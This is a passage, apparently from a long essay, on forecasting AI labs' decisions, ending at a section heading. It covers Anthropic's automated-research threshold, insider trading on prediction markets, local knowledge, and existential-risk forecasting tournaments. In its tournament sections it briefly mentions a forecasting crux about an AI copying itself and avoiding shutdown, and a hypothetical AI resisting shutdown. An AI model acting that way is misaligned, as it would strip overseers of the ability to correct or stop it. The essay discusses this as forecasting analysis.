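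Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

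A declaration of this kind is itself a forecast, so outsiders who want to predict it have to predict Anthropic's own forecast. They also lack much of the evidence. METR studied the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered forecasts for future models.

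People with unusual access still disagree about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nonetheless leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by that date. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Cotra as interpreting the later evidence to mean that it had already done so. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range is so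 wide, the date of the declaration is much easier to forecast and score than the date of the crossing.

The declaration also shows what the February revision changed. Under the old policy, people generally understood a comparable threshold for automated research to require protection against state-backed hackers, a requirement that Karnofsky thought would mean pausing or nearly pausing. Less than nine months after the revision, Anthropic met the new threshold. It now plans to record critical AI development work and monitor it with AI, attempt ambitious security research, and systematically assess its models' alignment. None of these measures requires it to pause. A forecaster who correctly predicted the declaration but relied on the 2023 policy for its consequences would have expected a far more disruptive event.

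### FutureSearch's open forecast

The most detailed open forecast on Anthropic's thresholds, from FutureSearch, gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will formally announce a next-tier capability before 21 May 2027. Anthropic would meet this condition by stating publicly that a model has crossed the next threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or automated AI research, or by activating the equivalent safeguards.

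FutureSearch thinks Anthropic's November statement does not settle the question. The statement was about the company's overall progress and named no model. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. FutureSearch's reading is reasonable, but the mismatch comes partly from how the question is written. Anthropic's policy allows the pace of progress across many models to meet the threshold, whereas the question requires one model to cross it.

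FutureSearch therefore expects a yes to come mainly through safeguards. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to stronger monitoring and security work. Its roadmap targets 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, and the next Risk Report is due by about February. There may be an earlier opportunity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish an analysis within weeks of where the company stands against its policy, together with new safety measures.

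FutureSearch thinks the other routes are less likely. Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, but it falls in the lower tier because it can't carry out novel attacks on its own. In biology and chemistry, it is below the next threshold because it persistently makes errors of scientific judgement.

The main risk to the forecast is again Anthropic's wording. Anthropic might put all the new safeguards in place but call them policy updates or progress on its roadmap, and a newly listed company has legal reasons to choose its words carefully. FutureSearch's 78% is consistent with, for example, a 90% chance that Anthropic will report the safeguards in time and an 87% chance that its description will then satisfy the rules. These rules suit Anthropic's habits better than those of the ASL-3 market, because they accept the activation of safeguards without a firm claim about a model.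 The forecast's squared error will be 0.05 if the answer is yes and 0.61 if it is no.

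## Inside information and location

An Anthropic employee who has seen a draft of the company's next Risk Report could improve on FutureSearch's 78% without any forecasting skill. It is hard to measure how much such access helps in general, because people who have it seldom publish forecasts and the exchanges forbid them to bet on it. The direct evidence is therefore mostly one researcher's estimate and some suspicious bets. The evidence on whether living near the labs helps is all indirect, and the best of it comes from studies of stock analysts.

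### The 2.5-month estimate

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated how useful it would be to see what an employee at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic normally sees. His median guess was that it would be as useful to him as learning now everything he would otherwise know in 2.5 months.

Shlegeris used "useful" to mean useful for making AI go well, which is the purpose of his work. Details of how a lab trains its models to behave could be very valuable in that sense without helping him predict a launch date. His figure of 2.5 months is therefore his own judgement about useful knowledge, not a measured gain in forecasting accuracy. He says it is close to the median view of the lab staff he has asked, and that he would like someone to survey them properly.

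The figure also depends on how much Shlegeris already knows. Some lab researchers already tell him things that sound like leaks. A forecaster who knows nobody at a lab would probably learn more from the same job.

For the events of the weeks after Shlegeris wrote, a job at Anthropic would have been a much poorer guide than a crystal ball, whatever it was worth for his research. At the time, he understood that Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos. A crystal ball with a range of 2.5 months would have shown him the public launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, the government's order three days later, the limits on GPT-5.6 and Fable's return on 1 July. As an Anthropic employee, he might have learned of the launch in advance. He could not have learned of the order that way, because it began outside the company, and he would have learned little about OpenAI's dealings with the White House.

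### What employees know and don't know

Shlegeris thinks employees' most important advantage is in safety work, where they know how labs train models to behave as intended, what tends to go wrong, and how staff deal with it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. One reader of his essay thought labs were already fairly open about this. If Shlegeris is right, though, this knowledge should help employees forecast some safety decisions. For example, someone who has watched a model misbehave in testing can better predict whether the lab will delay it.

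Shlegeris ranks early knowledge of models second. OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. By 2026 the delays were usually shorter. Anthropic, for example, published test results for Mythos a month after its staff began using it. He ranks technical secrets last. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. Shlegeris doubts that many such secrets remain, partly because openly available models aren't far behind the best closed ones. Another reader found this hard to reconcile with their impression that labs have kept many trade secrets, and added that people inside a lab often work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed.

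Employees can also be badly surprised. ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's v3 model was much better than most staff at US labs seem to have expected. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the training method behind o1.

Labs also keep some information from their own staff. Shlegeris estimates that a technical job at a lab closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. The remaining gap may include much of what a forecaster most wants to know, such as whether the leadership is uneasy about a launch, so an engineer who knows a model well may still have to guess what the board will do with it.

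### Why the gap may shrink and then grow

Shlegeris expected employees' advantage to shrink at first because competition pushes labs to release models soon after finishing them. He thought OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it had with GPT-4.

The advantage could then grow if one lab pulled clearly ahead, for instance because its AI systems were speeding up its research. That lab would feel less pressure to release its best model and could keep it for its own staff. Each month of delay would also hide more progress, because research would be moving faster. And if labs sold finished products instead of direct access to their models, outsiders would learn less about the models underneath. Disclosure laws could offset some of this. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires labs to report every three months on risks from models they use internally,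 but those reports go to a state office, so forecasters may not see them.

Both trends may now be under way. OpenAI had five launches between July and October 2026, so its staff had little time to know about each ordinary model before the public did. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use. On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear their most advanced internal models are too powerful to release safely, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026). Inside knowledge may therefore be becoming less useful for forecasting routine launches and more useful for forecasting what a lab will withhold.

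### What 2.5 months would do to a score

Suppose an insider could see every launch 2.5 months ahead. A lab will launch a model in the next 12 months, with every moment equally likely, and forecasters estimate the probability that it will launch within six months. An outsider should forecast 50% and will get a Brier score of 0.25.

The insider's expected score takes three steps:

1. The chance that the launch falls within the next 2.5 months is 2.5/12, or 20.8%. The insider then sees it coming, forecasts 100% and scores 0.
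2. The other 79.2% of the time, the insider knows that the first 2.5 months will pass without a launch. Of the 9.5 months left, 3.5 fall before the deadline, so the right forecast is 3.5/9.5, or 36.8%. The expected score is 0.368 × 0.632, or 0.233.
3. The average over both cases is 0.208 × 0 + 0.792 × 0.233, or about 0.18.

The insider's score is about a quarter lower than the outsider's, usually because the insider knows that no launch is about to happen.

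For a deadline *d* months away, with *d* at least 2.5, the same steps give an expected score of (*d* − 2.5)(12 − *d*)/114. The size of the insider's edge depends heavily on the deadline:

| Will the launch come within | Outsider's forecast | Outsider's expected score | Insider's expected score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 0.076 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.188 | 0.039 | 79% |
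| 6 months | 50% | 0.250 | 0.184 | 26% |
| 9 months | 75% | 0.188 | 0.171 | 9% |
| 11 months | 92% | 0.076 | 0.075 | 2% |

An insider has a complete advantage on the question about next month but almost none on the 11-month question, where a small error of judgement would reduce the insider's accuracy more than inside access improves it.

The example overstates the advantage of real employees, who know their company's plans but can't be sure the company will carry them out. Suppose an employee knows that the lab plans to launch this month, and that one such plan in five slips past the deadline. The employee should forecast 80% and expect a score of 0.16, not 0. The example also assumes that the outsider has heard nothing. If leaks have already justified a forecast of 90%, the outsider expects a score of 0.09, and an employee's knowledge can improve the forecast only a little. Traders were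 in roughly that position in the last days before several launches, though not in the months before GPT-5.

### Bets placed just before launches

Prediction markets offer some evidence on short-range questions, since employees can use them to profit from confidential information. In early 2026, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that the company had fired an employee for doing this. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of WIRED's report on the case. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned a launch or made money.

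The same report describes how Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched Polymarket for signs of insider trading. Polymarket's trades are on a public ledger that shows what each account, or wallet, has bought but not who owns it. Based on each wallet's age, trading history and bet sizes, Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser.

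The browser bets look the most suspicious. In the 40 hours before the browser's launch, 13 wallets that had never traded before put $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of almost $24,000 each. In another case, a new wallet bet that Sam Altman would return two days after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

The Information found a smaller example in December 2025. A handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The Information also reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a single week, so it would not be surprising if a few accounts made $13,000 by luck.

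Flagged trades may not be insider trades. Someone who has just read a leak on social media may also open an account and bet heavily. One person can own many wallets, so 60 wallets might belong to far fewer people. The published figures for the browser include the number of new wallets that bet on the right outcome, but not the number that bet on the wrong one. If a dozen new wallets also bet on the wrong outcome, the 13 that bet on the right one would look much less remarkable.

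An employee who had known the browser's launch date for 2.5 months could have bought much earlier, probably at a lower price. OpenAI may have settled the date late, or the traders may have waited until they were sure. A late rush may also be easier for Unusual Whales to spot. On balance, bets placed within 40 hours of a launch are more consistent with days of advance knowledge than with months.

Research on Polymarket as a whole suggests that launch markets are the kind that attract insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date, which is how exchanges usually word questions about launches. It also cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million accounts, in which 3.14% were responsible for most of the price movement towards the correct outcome. They flagged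 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, as possibly trading on non-public information. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites a separate estimate, by Mitts and Ofir, of $143 million in anomalous profits over two years. These figures cover every subject on the site, including war and elections, and come from statistical screens, which can mistake a lucky trader for an informed one.

### What the bans do to prices

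Polymarket used to welcome informed traders. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios that the site gives people a financial incentive to reveal what they know, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In late March 2026, Polymarket published stricter rules that forbid trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome (Fortune, 2026).

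Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found that few of the more than 100 companies its reporters contacted had explicit rules about prediction markets. OpenAI was one of the few that did.

If the bans work, ordinary traders will lose less money to insiders, but prices will contain less inside information. Prices may therefore be a worse guide to later launches than the good final-week forecasts of 2025 and early 2026 suggest.

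### Living near the labs

No known published work compares how accurately people in the San Francisco Bay Area and people elsewhere forecast labs' decisions. Bay Area residents may have an advantage because people who live among lab employees have more chances to hear inside information. Shlegeris says he often gets good gossip about one lab from friends at another, and one of his readers thinks much more information flows between labs than from the labs to the public.

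But people can have inside information without living near a company's headquarters. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using a confidential internal tool to bet on Google-related markets. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million over seven weeks and made about $1.2 million. The engineer lives in Switzerland, so if the allegations are true, his access came from a company login and not from living near Google's headquarters in California.

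The best evidence on location comes from studies of stock analysts, whose earnings forecasts can be checked against public results and whose work locations are known. Malloy (2005), in *The Geography of Equity Analysis*, found that analysts near a company were more accurate and that their revised forecasts had more effect on its share price. The effects were strongest for companies in small cities and remote areas. Bae, Stulz and Tan (2008), in *Do local analysts know more?*, found that across 32 countries, analysts who lived in a company's country made more precise forecasts. The advantage was larger in countries where companies disclosed less. *Local versus foreign analysts' forecast accuracy* (2022) describes a continuing debate over whether local analysts are more accurate, although most studies find that they are.

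It isn't obvious which of these companies a frontier lab resembles. Labs disclose little about their plans, which should favour people nearby, but they are also among the most closely watched companies in the world, and San Francisco is not remote. Weisbenner and Ivković (2005), in *Local Does as Local Is*, found that American households earned 3.7% a year more on shares in local companies than on their other shares, but nothing extra on local companies in the S&P 500, an index of large and heavily followed firms. By analogy, living in San Francisco might help little in predicting the date of OpenAI's next flagship model, which thousands of people are trying to guess, but might help more with an obscure question, such as whether a lab will finish a security project on time.

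The local advantage may also be mostly short-term. *Has local informational advantage disappeared?* (Bernile, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) found that investors' long-term advantage in local shares vanished around 2000, but institutions' local trades still did better in the short term, even in large companies. Launch forecasts would probably follow the same pattern, since rumours about a launch tend to circulate shortly before it.

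Meeting people in person seems to be part of the reason. *Face-to-Face Social Interactions and Local Informational Advantage* (Basilico, 2026) summarises a study by Robin Lee of fund managers during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Once the managers could no longer meet executives, monthly returns on their local shares fell by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to distant ones. The decline came mostly from worse decisions to buy, which suggests that executives had used the meetings to pass on good news. A forecaster who meets lab staff socially may likewise hear more about the next model's strengths than about the reasons for any delay.

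Closeness to a project can make people too optimistic. *Cultural Proximity and the Processing of Financial Information* describes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 argument that insiders concentrate on the details of their own case, while outsiders compare it with similar ones. Someone who knows that a model has only two problems left to fix before launch may forget how often new ones arise.

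### Regional differences among AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers show large regional differences in forecasts of AI capabilities, but they don't cover labs' decisions. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asian respondents gave this a 50% chance within 30 years, and North Americans within 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted the answers.

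The differences were less consistent when the researchers considered particular jobs:

| Median years from 2016 until machines could do the job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All jobs | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

Asians and North Americans almost agreed on when machines would replace truck drivers, while Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers much sooner than the other two groups did. So no region was consistently more optimistic than the others.

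"Region" here means where respondents took their first degree. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere, so the results reflect where people trained more than where they live. Later surveys found the same tendency. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) analyses a 2019 survey in which researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023 the gap between Asia and all other regions combined was 11 years, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America alone, so the two figures don't show how far the gap has narrowed.

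Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so it isn't known which region's forecasters are more accurate. But the forecasts suggest that people who read much the same research can have very different expectations depending on where they learned the subject. Forecasters from one place may share an error that would partly cancel out in a more varied group.

### How shared rumours mislead a crowd

Local knowledge can improve each person's forecast and still make the average worse. Gerken and Painter (2020), in *The Value of Differing Points of View*, studied this using 5.4 million counts of parked cars from satellite images of 162 American retailers' stores, along with the locations of the analysts who followed those companies. The national count helped to predict a retailer's earnings, but the count in any one city added nothing once an analyst knew the national count.

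Analysts gave their local count too much weight anyway. One in Minneapolis who saw full car parks at Home Depot might raise a forecast for the whole company, while one in Cleveland who saw empty ones might lower it. These errors tend to cancel out when analysts work in many cities, but when they all work in the same city, the errors are in the same direction and remain in the average. Gerken and Painter found that average forecasts were less accurate for companies whose analysts were clustered together.

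They also found that when brokerages closed, the average forecast worsened more if a company lost its only analyst in a city than if it lost one of several in the same place, which suggests that the clustering itself caused the errors. Cen, Chang and Dasgupta find in *Do Analysts Learn from Each Other?* that individual analysts are more accurate when the others who follow the same company are more spread out, apparently because they learn from one another's forecasts.

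Clustering matters because averaging forecasts removes less error when the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* people forecast a launch date, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of *s* months, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). If ten people are each typically off by three months and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by just under one month. If the correlation is 0.5 because they all follow the same rumours, the average is typically off by 2.2 months. Adding 90 more people who follow the same rumours reduces that only to 2.1 months.

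A group of well-connected people can therefore be less accurate than a group of individually worse forecasters. If ten people in San Francisco are each typically off by two months, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average is typically off by 1.6 months. If ten people around the world are each typically off by three months, but their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average is typically off by 1.3 months. These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if the San Franciscans' errors were sufficiently less correlated. But the example shows that Bay Area forecasters could be more accurate than others individually and still be less accurate as a group.

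The leak before Fable 5's launch gave Kalshi's traders the right date but the wrong name, so those who relied on it all made the same mistake. Anyone who treated each report of the leak as separate confirmation, and became more confident with each one, would have done worse on Kalshi's question than someone who counted all the reports as a single rumour.

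## Prior beliefs about AI and the labs

Forecasters who have heard the same rumours about a lab can still disagree because they started with different beliefs, called priors, about AI or the lab. A poor prior can make forecasts less accurate, but researchers have tested this almost entirely on forecasts of AI capabilities and long-run risks, and hardly at all on forecasts of labs' decisions.

### Two forecasters and one promise

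Suppose a lab has promised to hold back each new model until outside testers have finished testing it. A trusting forecaster gives the lab an 80% chance of keeping this promise with its next model, and a cynic gives it 20%. The chief executive then complains in an interview that the testers are too slow. Both forecasters think a lab that will break the promise is three times as likely to make such a complaint as one that will keep it.

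Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The trusting forecaster's 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the lab will keep its promise. The complaint divides these odds by three, giving 4 to 3, or 57%. The cynic's 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 12, or about 8%. Further evidence of the same strength would move them like this:

| Separate pieces of evidence | Trusting forecaster | Cynic | Gap in percentage points |
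|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| One | 57% | 8% | 49 |
| Two | 31% | 3% | 28 |
| Three | 13% | 1% | 12 |

Both forecasters handle every piece of evidence correctly, but they are still 49 points apart after the first. Disagreement after seeing the same evidence therefore does not prove bias. Enough evidence would bring their forecasts together, but labs rarely provide three separate pieces of evidence about a single promise.

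This seems to conflict with a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people with identical priors can't disagree once their current forecasts and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the theorem but calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. That assumption is especially doubtful for labs, because there are so few past cases from which two people could learn the same prior.

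An honest prior can still be wrong and make forecasts less accurate. If labs keep half of such promises, a forecaster who always says 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 of one who always says 50%. A cynic who always says 20% also has an expected score of 0.34.

### When a prior becomes a bias

Forecasters become biased when they misread evidence to suit the view they already hold. Suppose the trusting forecaster judges the complaint only 1.2 times as likely to come from a lab that will break its promise as from one that will keep it, but would have said three times as likely if a disliked rival had made the complaint. The forecast then falls to 77% instead of 57%. Readers can't detect this bias from the 77% alone, because someone who started at 91% and gave the complaint its full weight would also reach 77%.

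One way to detect the bias is to ask forecasters beforehand how they would react to each possible piece of news. Suppose 60% of labs that would break a promise would complain about the testers, compared with 20% of labs that would keep it. The trusting forecaster, who starts at 80%, should then expect a complaint 28% of the time. The forecast should fall to 57% if the complaint comes and rise to 89% if it doesn't, for an average of 80%. A forecaster who rises to 89% without a complaint but falls only to 77% with one will average about 86%. Over many promises, such a forecaster grows more trusting by giving good news more weight than bad.

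*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction about political belief. Its two US studies, with 6,181 participants in total, defined rigidity as updating less in line with the evidence, so a person can hold an unusual opinion without being rigid. No known study of this kind has examined forecasts about labs.

The diagnosis is harder when the evidence comes from the lab itself. Suppose two forecasters each give a launch by June a 50% chance, and the lab then announces that it is on track. The first thinks labs make this announcement 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it isn't, so their forecast rises to 75%. The second agrees on the 90% but thinks labs also make the announcement 80% of the time when it isn't true, so their forecast rises only to 53%. Each has updated correctly given what they believe about the lab's candour.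 They could settle their disagreement by checking how often the lab's earlier announcements came true.

People don't always use such records well. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes experiments by Önkal and colleagues in which participants gave more weight to a forecaster's advice when they had experienced that forecaster's good record. High status alone didn't increase the weight they gave, but low status reduced it. By analogy, forecasters may discount a lab with a poor reputation even if it has usually met its launch dates.

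LEAP's panellists drew opposite conclusions about government restrictions from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, and their priors may have guided them. Both conclusions were sensible. To find out whether either was biased, the institute would have had to ask panellists before April 2026 what they would conclude if Anthropic withheld its next model and if it didn't.

### The persuasion tournament

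The largest attempt to change people's prior beliefs about AI through argument was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. Because no one could be paid in 2100 for correctly forecasting extinction, the institute gave bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

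The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

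Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't face an embarrassing result for decades. They also report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range but not short-range forecasts, and overestimated how much AI risk other participants would forecast.

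The failure to converge is weak evidence of bias, since the two forecasters in the example above would also have stayed far apart. The overestimate of other people's forecasts is stronger evidence, because researchers could check that error immediately. But someone can misjudge what their colleagues think and still read the evidence on AI fairly.

Several participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. They said the work was exhausting, feedback often took more than a week, and comment threads were a poor place to argue about something so complicated. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He wrote that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before. He had forgotten that smart people still believed this,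 and had no good reply ready. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length.

Selection also shaped the experts' priors. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The results may therefore be closer to the views of experts who volunteer to spend months thinking about extinction than to those of experts in general.

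Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from a general sense of how dangerous the world is rather than from knowledge of AI. Some of it may also come from how people handle tiny probabilities. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect. Even so, forecasters who give a 1% chance that a lab will pause for a year may be using the figure as a conventional way to say "very unlikely" rather than as a considered prior.

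### The scores

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities the two groups had given to results that AI later achieved. The MATH benchmark tests competition mathematics, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

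| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these forecasts were scored as four yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score would be about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than always answering 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a separate experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

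Over all 38 questions, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The green technology questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI didn't carry over to the full set. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated by a wider margin how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In both fields, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, and this prior made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

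The superforecasters' low forecasts for AI were not obviously unreasonable in 2022. McCluskey says that someone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of hype. The superforecasters took their base rate from a long record that no longer applied.

Individual participants did no better than an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. Pooling forecasts can cancel out the effects of priors that differ between participants, but not the effect of a prior that almost everyone shares.

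The scores also did not show whose view of the long run was better. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. The groups had made similar forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2030 and disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do to the world, which a question about a mathematics test can hardly settle. When the institute told superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

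This evidence concerns capabilities, technology and risk, though one question also touched on how much labs choose to spend on training a model. The superforecasters' median forecast for the largest training cost by 2024 was $35 million. By July 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, a leak had put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. This is only one question and the higher figure is from a leak, but the error is in the same direction as those on benchmarks.

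### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents must be able to state each other's case fairly and must look for evidence that would change their own minds. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides talked by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator.

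The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the worried group lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4 as their reason, so a good deal of even this small convergence was due to the news.

Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of their disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the median worried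 participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would have narrowed a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5. The effect is small partly because a low forecast limits how much someone can expect to raise it. A person whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Similarly, someone who gives a lab a 2% chance of a long pause can expect at most a 10% chance of later evidence raising that forecast to 20%.

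One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people trust their peers to notice new evidence than because they want to conform. Whatever the reason, the finding seems relevant to forecasts about labs, since a forecaster whose friends all distrust a lab may be slow to form a better opinion of it.

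Prior beliefs can also affect how forecasters interpret vague questions. Asked "Will an AI resist being shut down?", a worried forecaster may picture an AI defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless event that technically meets the rules, so the two are forecasting different things. "Will the lab keep its promise?" has the same problem, since a cynic may imagine a token gesture and a trusting forecaster a real sacrifice.

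### Timelines and confidence

The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a more direct check on whether beliefs about AI affect accuracy. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 made higher forecasts for benchmarks than people with longer timelines. Epoch AI compared the two groups' accuracy scores on the five benchmarks, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the long-timeline group +0.059. If timelines made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would still appear about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

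This result covers only capabilities. It can't show how a real sceptic would have done, because most respondents expected progress that most people would consider fast. Timelines are also an imperfect guide to what someone expects of the next year. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone can believe this because they think benchmarks measure progress poorly, without expecting scores to rise slowly.

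Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Usable ranges | Share containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 111 | 57.7% |

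Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the answer, so this group was not badly overconfident. The revenue ranges look much too narrow, but all 111 were scored against the same unexpected result, and one surprising year can make a whole group look overconfident. Revenue is also the question most directly about the labs, although it measures their business results rather than their decisions.

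### Nine months of LEAP

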